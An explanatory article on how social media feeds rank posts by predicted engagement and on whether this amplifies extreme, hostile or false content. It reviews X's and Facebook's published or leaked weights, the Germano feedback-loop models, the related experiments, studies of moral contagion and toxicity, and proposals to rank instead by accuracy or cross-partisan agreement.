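# Whether ranking algorithms reward extreme content, and whether AI could reward accuracy and broad agreement instead

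## How feeds are ranked and what is in dispute

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a service such as Facebook, X or TikTok shows its users. Early feeds mostly listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Some services still offer this chronological feed as an option, but the large ones now default to a ranked feed, in which a program predicts which posts each user will react to and puts those at the top. The reactions that services record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, are together called engagement. Critics say that ranking by predicted engagement favours extreme, hostile or false posts, and some researchers have proposed using artificial intelligence to favour accurate or widely accepted claims instead.

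### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

Platforms rank posts because there are more than users can get through. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it launched its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds (cited in computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Some rule had to determine which 30% they saw, and showing the newest posts first was one such rule.

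*Better Feeds*, a guide for lawmakers and platforms by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), says that building a feed usually takes four stages. First, moderation removes posts that break the rules. A fast, rough search then picks out candidates, posts that the user might plausibly care about, from a stock that can run to billions. Next, ranking gives each candidate a score. A last pass adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding five posts in a row by the same person. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's code from August 2026, reports that X narrows a few thousand candidates to the 35 posts that reach the user.

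The ranking stage is where the dispute lies. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimate rests on a simple idea, as Narayanan describes it: look at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The service then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that its engineers have set for that action, and adds up the results:

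score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and a runs over the actions that the service counts. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on seeing the post, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The service sorts the candidate posts by score, highest first, a method called engagement-based ranking.

Twitter, now X, published its version of the formula in 2023. It was the first major platform to do so, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The documentation that X (2026) released with newer code has the same sum over fifteen predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. Other platforms use different factors. YouTube, for example, ranks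 mainly by expected watch time.

An example shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a service counts three actions, giving a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. (These numbers are invented; real weights differ between platforms and change over time.) The service has two posts to rank for one user.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
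| A friend's garden photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0 = 0.20 |
| An insult aimed at a rival party | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29 |

The insult ranks above the photo, although nobody at the imaginary service set out to promote insults. This user is less than half as likely to like the insult as the photo but three times as likely to reply to it, and replies have a weight of 10. If that weight were 2, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.12 to the insult's 0.05.

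JOPR points out that the weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not the number of reactions a post has already had. People often misread the weights as a tally, as if one reply were worth ten likes. A hundred angry replies can still affect a post's ranking by changing what the model predicts for the next viewer.

Published code therefore answers only part of the question. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system and now relies on a model that learns from users' past engagement to determine relevance. The code shows which actions count, and a fuller release in August 2026 also included the weights, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. Someone still has to measure whether the model predicts more replies to insults than to posts about gardens, because that depends on people's behaviour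 and the data.

### Four claims inside one charge

The Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, puts the charge in a typical form. A model trained on engagement learns that posts which attract a lot of attention are interesting to others, and populist and right-wing actors get a disproportionate share of that attention through emotional content, insults and disinformation. That may be right. But it runs together things that could be true or false separately, and the wider public argument adds more. At least four claims are in play:

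1. Extreme posts draw more engagement than other posts.
2. Ranked feeds show more extreme posts than some baseline feed would.
3. Seeing those posts changes what people think or feel.
4. The reward of a larger audience changes what people post.

The platforms' own records are the obvious evidence for the claim about engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". (What users say they want to see, as opposed to what they click on, is called their stated preference.) Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues, who quote his note, argue that ranking helps produce it by encouraging creators to make whatever gets engagement. People also pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a count of likes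 partly reflects where the algorithm had already put the post.

Even a solid finding here would not establish that ranked feeds show more extreme posts, because reports and blocks lower the ranking of some, moderation removes others, and a heavily weighted action might favour other content, such as baby pictures. To test that claim, researchers have to count the extreme posts in a ranked feed and in a baseline feed. They use the term "amplification" for how much more of some content the ranked feed shows than the baseline does.

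It is harder to establish whether seeing the posts changes people, because those who see a lot of angry politics may have been angry already. Comparing heavy and light users cannot separate these two explanations, so researchers usually assign people to feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the feed if it is larger than chance would produce.

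Researchers most often look for effects on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

Studies also report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure across people, which puts different surveys on one scale. The two units can leave quite different impressions, even when both are reported accurately. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or to have them altered by one of five alternative algorithms. On average, the alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader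 index of affective polarization by 0.03 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.03 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 51st, which seems negligible. But according to the same paper, the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of growth.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment on X in which moving people from the chronological to the ranked feed raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not change their affective polarization. Measuring only polarization would have missed the effects on engagement and political opinions.

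Ranking algorithms may also change what people post. Narayanan cites research on American politicians who became less civil on Twitter as their uncivil posts drew more attention, and a former social media producer at Fox News who described posting divisive material to get comments. If many people adapt like this, the damage reaches everybody, including those who read a chronological feed. Experiments that give some users a different feed assume that each user's behaviour is independent of the others', but both groups still read posts written with the same ranking algorithm in mind. Such an experiment could therefore find no effect even if ranking greatly changed what people post.

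### Extreme in what way, and compared with what

"Extreme" covers at least four properties, which studies measure separately: distance from the political centre, hostility towards political opponents, toxicity (rude or abusive language on any subject), and falsehood. A post can have just one of them. A courteous essay in favour of abolishing private property is only ideologically extreme, and an obscene rant about a referee is only toxic. A calm, friendly post recommending a useless cancer cure is only false, but it probably does more harm than the rant.

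Studies of X have measured several different things that are easily confused. In its review of earlier work, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists audits which found that the platform's ranking amplified right-leaning politics, low-credibility posts, emotional and toxic posts, and divisive posts. Right-leaning politics can be close to the centre or far from it. Posts are usually rated as low-credibility because of the website they link to, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

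Whether X amplifies partisan content can also depend on the content's political leaning and on who is reading. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 American election. Each account was operated by a language model, an AI system trained on text, playing a fixed character. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed accounts with right-leaning characters fewer of them than the chronological feed did.

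Most studies use the chronological feed as their baseline, because platforms offer it and everyone understands it. But ranked and chronological feeds differ in which posts they include as well as in how they order them. Moehring and colleagues note that X draws roughly half of the candidate posts for its ranked feed from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed includes posts from those accounts only when followed accounts share them. If someone follows only knitters, their chronological feed contains almost no politics, so nearly any political post in the ranked feed counts as amplification. The same algorithm could produce the opposite result for someone who follows forty political firebrands, since their baseline is already full of political posts. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of ordering has to sort one fixed set of posts in two ways.

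The chronological feed is also biased. It favours whoever posts most often, which rewards something close to spam. It also reflects earlier ranking, because ranking can change whom people follow. In the X experiment, people on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. This may help explain why switching back did not undo the change in opinions. The chronological feed can still be useful for comparison, but an amplification figure means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

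### What AI might reward instead

Ranked feeds already use AI. X's ranking model, for example, is adapted from the one behind the chatbot Grok. Reformers want to change what the ranking systems optimize for, and their proposals use language models in three ways. The first is to rank posts by qualities such as informativeness or civility instead of predicted engagement. The second is to write short corrections to attach to misleading posts, or statements on disputed issues that people on both sides could endorse. The third is to answer people's questions through a chatbot, in place of a feed.

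In each job the model could be used to favour accuracy or broad agreement, and advocates sometimes talk as if pursuing one would also achieve the other. The algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested include an example of each. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Another inserted news from 95 outlets that experts rate as credible.

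A ranking that rewards broad agreement can fail to reward accuracy. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, but Americans are divided by party over this, so a ranking that rewarded approval from both parties would tend to push down a plain statement of it. The same rule would not push down the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, which many parents believe, whatever their politics. Controlled trials in which neither the families nor the testers knew who had been given sugar found no such effect.

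Ranking for agreement still has a practical advantage over ranking for accuracy. A service can estimate agreement from people's ratings, but ranking for accuracy requires some person, institution or model to decide what is true, and people distrust those judges on the most contested subjects. Many political posts also make no factual claim. Accuracy is little help in ranking a post about what a fair tax system would look like, and there may be no better target than approval from both sides.

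## Models of why counting reactions could favour extreme posts

The insult outranked the garden photo because the imaginary service gave replies a large weight. Whether real services produce the same result depends on who reacts to what. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) built a mathematical model in which they assumed that people with strong views react more than people with moderate ones. Extreme posts rise in this model even though neither the platform nor its users want to mislead anyone.

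For example, suppose a service has 800 moderate users and 100 partisan users. A moderate post gets 200 clicks and 16 reactions, all from the moderates. An extreme post gets 60 clicks and 30 reactions, all from the partisans. The service ranks posts by clicks + η × reactions, where η is the number of clicks that one reaction (a like or share) is worth.

| η | Moderate post: 200 + 16η | Extreme post: 60 + 30η |
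|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60 |
| 5 | 280 | 210 |
| 10 | 360 | 360 |
| 20 | 520 | 660 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 3,060 |

The extreme post leads once η exceeds 10. Only 30 of the 900 users reacted to it, but everyone sees the same ranking, so the moderates see it above the post they preferred. It ranks first because the partisans reacted to half of what they clicked on and the moderates to 8%. If the partisans had also reacted to 8%, the extreme post would have had about five reactions. The moderate post would then lead at every value of η, and raising η would widen its lead.

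### From reactions to exposure

Germano and colleagues model this as a feedback loop. Their model has a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's beliefs about the answer and the positions of news items are both scattered around the truth in a bell curve. People arrive one at a time and see the items ranked by popularity, with headlines that reveal only which side each item is on. Most people prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

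After reading an item, a person may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. People do this only if the item's position is close to their own belief. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The next person sees the updated order.

The key assumption is about who highlights. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a person is the highlighting type at all is

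p = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of that person's belief from the midpoint between the two sides, in standard deviations. Someone exactly at the midpoint never highlights. One standard deviation out, the chance is 39%, and two out it is 86%.

After many rounds, the clicks that go to items at position y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common such items are, and h(y) is how many highlights they attract per click. If η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items and peak at the truth. As η grows, h(y) matters more. h(y) is low near the truth, because people there rarely highlight, and low at the far ends, because hardly anyone is there. It peaks in between on each side, so clicks come to form two humps with a dip at the truth. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". The accurate items are still on the platform, but they rank lower.

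In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. An index of the gap between what the two sides clicked on rose from 1.8 to 2.8. These figures are in the model's own units, so we can infer little from them about the size of any real effect. "Polarization" in this model means a difference in what the two sides read, and doesn't directly measure how warmly they feel towards each other.

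Total engagement also rises with η, because the people who highlight most see more posts they want to highlight. A company that cares only about engagement would therefore choose a very large η, whereas a regulator who cares only about misinformation and polarization would choose one near zero. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would lower η without requiring anyone to decide which posts are true.

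A flat tax of this kind could backfire, though. When Germano and colleagues reran their model with everyone equally likely to highlight, whatever their beliefs, raising η to 100 reduced the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7 and the polarization index from 1.8 to 1.3. Most people in the model are nearly right, so when all of them react at the same rate, counting reactions pools their knowledge. Restaurant reviews may work like this. They therefore see no need to tax non-political content and suggest that the tax could target topics such as politics and health. This would require sorting posts by topic, which is easier than sorting them by truth.

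So the model gives reason to expect reactions to favour extreme posts only where people with strong views react more often, as they do for political news in the Facebook data that the paper cites. If partisans and centrists reacted to political posts at similar rates, the model would predict that counting reactions works against extreme posts.

The result about truth also assumes that beliefs and news items both centre on the truth, so an item far from the middle is necessarily wrong. This assumption is easier to doubt, because on many real questions the truth is much closer to one side's position than to the other's. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change if the midpoint between the sides is far from the truth. Evidence that reactions push people towards ideological extremes would therefore not establish that they push people towards falsehood. Establishing that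 would require someone to rate the posts for accuracy.

The model also doesn't cover what people believe after clicking. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two large panel surveys of Americans, on the 2020 election and on Covid-19, along with records of participants' online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with any significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett compared amounts of use, not ranking methods, so this finding does not refute the model. But it is a reason not to assume that more clicks on inaccurate items mean more people are misinformed.

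The model counts the reactions a post has already received, while large platforms predict how each viewer will react. In the example above, a platform that predicted well enough would keep showing moderates the moderate post, however excited the partisans were about the other one.

Germano and colleagues deal with part of this by giving each side its own ranking. A second number, λ (lambda), sets how far each side's ranking ignores the other side's behaviour, from 0 (one shared ranking) to 1 (two separate ones). Raising λ increases engagement and polarization but hardly affects misinformation. The personalization is still coarse because mild conservatives share a ranking with the most extreme conservatives. Finer personalization would presumably reduce extreme users' influence on mild ones without moderating what the extreme users themselves see.

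In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to shares and reactions and less to plain clicks, which amounts to raising η. Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in surveys, comparing Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the change. The internet users became about 5 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, where 36% of respondents had been before. Their affective polarization rose by 0.067 on an index with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 SD. (The paper's text gives 0.9 SD, which does not match its table.) In the United States, Facebook users shifted away from moderate positions by 4 to 7 points relative to users of other platforms.

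These shifts fit the model, but other things could explain them. The Italian effect became significant only in the third month after the change, and Italy held a general election on 4 March 2018 in which the Five Star Movement, a party that had developed online, came first. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, but that does not remove any later effect of the election on opinion. Facebook's change also made feeds more personalized, so the surveys cannot separate η from λ.

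### The loop with real people in it

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on Americans recruited online. The team, which includes Germano and Gómez, first circulated its results in October 2025. Participants stated their position on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, each on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. For each topic, they saw ten articles about a single event, two from each part of the political spectrum, and clicked on one. They then reported whether, on social media, they would like the article, share it, do both or do neither.

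The researchers first checked the model's assumptions on 432 people, who saw the articles in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one just below it, other things being equal. This compounds over ten places, making the top article about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People clicked on articles matching their own position about one and a half to two times as often as expected by chance. After clicking, about half of those with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of those with moderate or centrist views.

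That last difference is much smaller than in the worked example or in the original model, where people at the midpoint never react, and it may be too mild to drive the loop. D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated the measured behaviour 1,000 times for every combination of η and λ they tried, with 250 artificial users in each simulation. Raising either η or λ made the clicked articles more extreme and widened the gap between left and right.

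Personalization had a stronger effect than rewarding reactions. With λ at 1 and no reward for reactions, polarization was higher than with a shared ranking and η at 100. The clicked articles were about as extreme on two topics and more extreme on the other two. If that is right, a reform that only cut the weight on likes would leave much of the problem, because clicks alone can sort people once each side has its own ranking.

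The experiment on the feedback loop had 1,534 participants, whose clicks and reactions changed the order that later participants saw. It compared only two settings, a shared ranking based on clicks (λ = 0, η = 0) and a fully personalized ranking in which a reaction counted as 100 clicks (λ = 1, η = 100). For each setting and topic, three separate rankings started in random order, and each changed over about 250 visits.

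In the shared ranking, centrist articles rose to an average place of 2.4 out of ten. Under the other setting, they fell to 3.9 for left-leaning users and 5.5 for right-leaning ones. Far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 in the ranking shown to right-leaning users. Participants on both the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist articles. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly.

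This is good evidence that the two features together can shift what people read. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the shift, and only the simulations separate them. Testing people with a high η and a shared ranking would show which was responsible. If their clicks became no more extreme, the original argument about reactions would be much weaker, and personalization would look like the main cause.

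The statistics also need care because clicks within one ranking influence each other, and three rankings per condition are too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as a single observation. The researchers got the same pattern when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which reduces this concern. Extremism rose on every topic, though not significantly for climate change, and polarization rose on every topic except gender policies. The researchers classified articles by the politics of the outlet and did not rate their accuracy, so the experiment did not test "crowding out the truth".

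### What posters learn

In both studies, the set of articles stays the same however they are ranked. Real posters can see what gets attention and adjust what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has focused too much on whether a ranked feed changes its reader. Posters learn from the ranking which messages spread, and over time this changes what is available for anyone to read.

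Clementson uses the argument to explain the mixed results of experiments that change individual users' feeds, since these experiments would miss a change in what everyone posts. The point is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a null result from such an experiment no longer counts against it. The supply argument needs separate evidence on what posters do.

Some of that evidence comes from *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which helped explain why they intended to post more of them. On this account, ranking can change what people post even if they never check their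 own likes, because they also learn from their feeds what others seem to be doing.

Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, review evidence for a more direct kind of learning. Users learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate, and repeatedly sharing such posts can become a habit. This habit could also form on a chronological feed, since it has likes too, but ranking by engagement would strengthen it by showing popular posts to more people and so earning them more likes. The simulated network is better evidence about ranking because the researchers varied the algorithm. Its weakness is that it measured what people intended to post, in a setting where they had no followers to gain or lose.

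A stronger test would follow the same posters through a change in ranking across a whole country or platform. If the supply argument is right, their posts should gradually change, and those who depend most on reaching strangers should change most. Habits might take a while to fade, but if a platform stopped rewarding reactions and its regular posters carried on exactly as before for a year or two, the argument would look weak.

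### Toxicity without engagement ranking

These mechanisms might still explain only a small part of the problem. Farrell and Shalizi (2024), in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, ask what the internet would look like if it had stayed roughly as it was in 2012, without machine-learned ranking. By "toxicity" they mainly mean distorted or false beliefs, a wider use of the word than "rude or abusive language". In their imagined internet, anyone can publish, search engines rank pages partly by how many others link to them, and nothing is personalized.

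They assume, following the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that people reason largely to justify what they already want to believe. Each day one dissatisfied person goes looking for such a justification. With probability ρ (rho) this person joins an existing group that offers one, and a group's chance of getting the newcomer is proportional to its size. Otherwise the person starts a new group. Large groups therefore attract more newcomers and grow larger still. The share of groups with k members ends up falling roughly as

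k^−(1 + 1/ρ)

This makes group sizes very uneven. With ρ at 2/3, Farrell and Shalizi's illustrative value, a million searchers would form about 333,000 groups. About 60% would have a single member, while around fourteen would have a thousand or more. Better search engines raise ρ by making congenial groups easier to find, which puts more people into the largest groups. The very large groups could not form if the same million people could search only within separate communities of a thousand, which is closer to how people searched before the web.

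The mathematics explains only the size of the groups, and would apply equally to people looking for knitting patterns. The explanation for why the groups believe falsehoods depends on the assumptions that searchers want a plausible justification more than the truth, and that nothing on the internet obliges them to answer critics. Farrell and Shalizi cite Wikipedia, where editors have to argue with each other under shared rules of evidence, as an example of how a different design can produce better information from the same kind of people.

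Farrell and Shalizi's argument gives reason to doubt that removing engagement algorithms would cure the internet. But they acknowledge that the algorithms may make things worse, even if other causes are enough to produce the problem. Estimating how much engagement ranking adds would require comparing similar communities with and without it. If forums and messaging groups with good search but no engagement ranking had far fewer large communities built around false beliefs, Farrell and Shalizi's explanation would be much weaker.

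Simulations with artificial users support the same conclusion as their thought experiment. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform where language models, each playing a person with a given background and politics, could post, repost and follow one another. The platform had no elaborate system for predicting engagement, but the users still formed partisan clusters, a small elite received most of the attention, and more partisan users gained greater reach.

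Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, but none helped much. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme content. They suggest the cause is that reposting and following reinforce each other: people repost what provokes them, reposts reach new readers, and some of those readers follow the original author. If so, the loop in Germano's model does not need a formula that counts reactions, because a repost raises exposure by itself. Turning off the ranking but keeping the repost button would then remove only part of the loop.

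How much to trust this result depends on whether language models repost and follow as people do. They learned from text that includes a lot of online argument, and a model told to play a strong partisan may exaggerate how one behaves. Comparing the models' behaviour with real repost and follow records would help test this. If people reposted partisan posts less often than models assigned the same politics, the polarized pattern could come from the language models rather than the platform's design.

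## What people react to and what platforms count

The feedback loop in these models starts with people reacting more to extreme posts than to moderate ones. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) made the best-known attempt to measure this on real platforms, in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress. In each one they counted the words that referred to Democrats or liberals and to Republicans or conservatives, using lists of politicians' names and labels such as "far-right". They also counted emotional words. They then estimated how the number of shares varied with each kind of word, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers.

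On average, each additional word about the other side was associated with 67% more shares. The increase ranged from 29% to 57% for news outlets and from 58% to 180% for members of Congress. Words about the poster's own side had no consistent effect. They were associated with fewer retweets for members of Congress, but did slightly better than words about opponents on conservative outlets' Facebook pages. Negative emotional words had about a fifth of the effect of words about the other side.

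A mention of an opponent is not necessarily hostile, though. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached. It counts as out-group language because it names Trump, but that news would have spread however anyone worded it. Many other posts do seem to have stirred up hostility, since on liberal outlets' pages each word about the other side more than tripled the number of "angry" reactions.

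The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of hostility and politics. Posts that name an opponent are nearly always political, while other posts by members of Congress include holiday greetings. In one later sample of posts from X, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, so posts that name an opponent may get some of their extra engagement because they are political.

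The number of shares also partly reflects ranking, as PsyPost noted in its report on the study, because Facebook and Twitter had already decided who saw these posts and how often. Dividing shares by views would remove only part of this effect, because a good ranking system shows a post to the people most likely to share it.

### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied 563,312 tweets on three political issues. They found that each moral-emotional word in a tweet, such as "shame" or "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

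In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn doubted that correlations of this sort show much. To illustrate this, they counted the letters X, Y and Z instead of moral words, and called the effect "XYZ contagion". Messages with more of these letters spread further in four of their six datasets, according to a passage from the paper quoted on a science blog (Bownds, 2022). The letters themselves don't make people share a tweet, but longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also give people more to share. In a very large dataset, even a trivial difference also passes a significance test.

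The original finding has held up better than this might suggest. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) registered their analysis in advance and ran it on 849,266 new messages. The topics included Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court and masks in the pandemic, according to Tech Policy Press. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated 12% more shares per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The increases compound, so at that rate a message with three such words would get about 40% more shares than a similar message with none.

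That makes a fluke unlikely. The result also held when the language model GPT-3.5 identified the moral-emotional messages, so it does not depend on one crude word list. But a replication on the same kind of data can repeat the same confounding, and ranking had also affected who saw these messages.

The effect also varies with the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional words spread widely on Chinese social media when people framed an issue around individuals. The effect was weaker for questions of governance, and could reverse once the analysis accounted for very active users.

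Experiments avoid the ranking problem by changing the message and asking people what they would do with it. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional language increased people's intention to share. They also found a possible motive, which is that partisans who share such messages look more committed to their own side, though people on the other side see them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Someone who cares mostly about their standing among allies would accept the other side's disapproval. What people say they would share may differ from what they actually share, so these experiments and the records of real posts each make up for a weakness in the other.

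People may share a post without caring much about it. PsyPost describes a study of 1.2 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Moral outrage helped the petitions spread but did not always bring signatures. A ranking system based on shares would have scored those posts as successes even when they did not lead to signatures.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues directly tested whether toxic posts hold people's attention. Volunteers installed a browser extension, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. People in that group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the other volunteers. Their own posts were also less toxic. Stray and colleagues cite the study as causal evidence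 that toxic content attracts engagement.

This is the strongest evidence that toxic posts benefit the platform, at least over a few weeks, but it does not show that users wanted to see them. A survey experiment in the same paper suggested that toxic posts attract people partly through curiosity, and that more engagement does not necessarily leave them better off.

The experiment also does not show what would happen if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone. The study did not include the people whom harassment had already driven away. If enough of them came back, total use could rise even if each current user spent less time on the platform. The result does not establish that political hostility or falsehood has the same effect on use as toxicity.

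### Facebook's points for comments

Companies had to choose what to count. Zuckerberg presented Facebook's change of January 2018 as a way to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to journalists show how the company scored these interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Facebook adjusted these points for how close the two people were but did not subtract any for rudeness, so a long, angry comment from a relative earned as much as a long, kind one.

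According to the documents, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. A political party in Poland told the company that the new algorithm had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The supply argument predicts this kind of shift, but the figure is one party's estimate, and the party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own tone.

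Rathje and colleagues suggest that the change may have favoured posts about political opponents, because such posts attracted the comments, shares and angry reactions that Facebook had begun to reward. They also cite a Facebook team's 2018 warning that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Executives reportedly shut down the team's research.

A later change to a single weight is more informative because fewer other things changed at the same time. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post*'s *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, reported that Facebook began counting the "angry" reaction five times as much as a like in 2017. In 2019, company data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxicity. Facebook reduced the reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero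 in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity did not fall. Outsiders know this only through leaked summaries and cannot check the analysis. If the analysis is right, the weight had exposed users to more harmful content without making them more active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook must choose between reducing such content and keeping users active.

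A Facebook spokesperson disputed the larger charge, telling the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In 2020 Facebook's vice-president of global affairs had compared the platform to a mirror held up to society. Jay Van Bavel, who worked on the studies of out-group and moral language, argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that the mirror distorts, because a small number of extreme voices dominate what everyone sees. The spokesperson's point about history is fair, but the documents concern what Facebook's ranking added to existing divisions.

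In August 2021 Facebook said it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In January 2025 its parent, Meta, announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts a user follows much like other content, and rank them on signals such as likes and views. Unlike X, Meta has not released a list of weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a comment counts in Facebook's ranking at the end of 2026.

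### X's changing prices

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023. Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, presented the release as an act of transparency and a way to get volunteers to improve the algorithm. According to a list published by the software vendor OpenTweet, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author answered 75. In an early reading quoted by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets instead of 13.5. Twitter updated the file soon after the release, which may explain the difference.

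X switched to its Grok-based ranker in January 2026 and published the new weights in August. The weight for a reply had fallen to 5. To use invented numbers again, suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Under the 2023 weights, the like would add 0.025 to the post's score and the reply 0.0675, nearly three times as much. Under the August 2026 weights, each would add 0.025.

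JOPR found that a reply has a weight of 20, four times the usual weight, when the post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other. This looks like another attempt to do what Facebook wanted in 2018, which was to reward conversation between people who know each other, but with a much smaller reward for arguing with strangers.

X keeps changing the weights. Mick, an X user who read the code in late 2026, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. The table shows how many likes three of the weights are equal to.

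| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | 27 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −148 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −738 | −468 | −331 |

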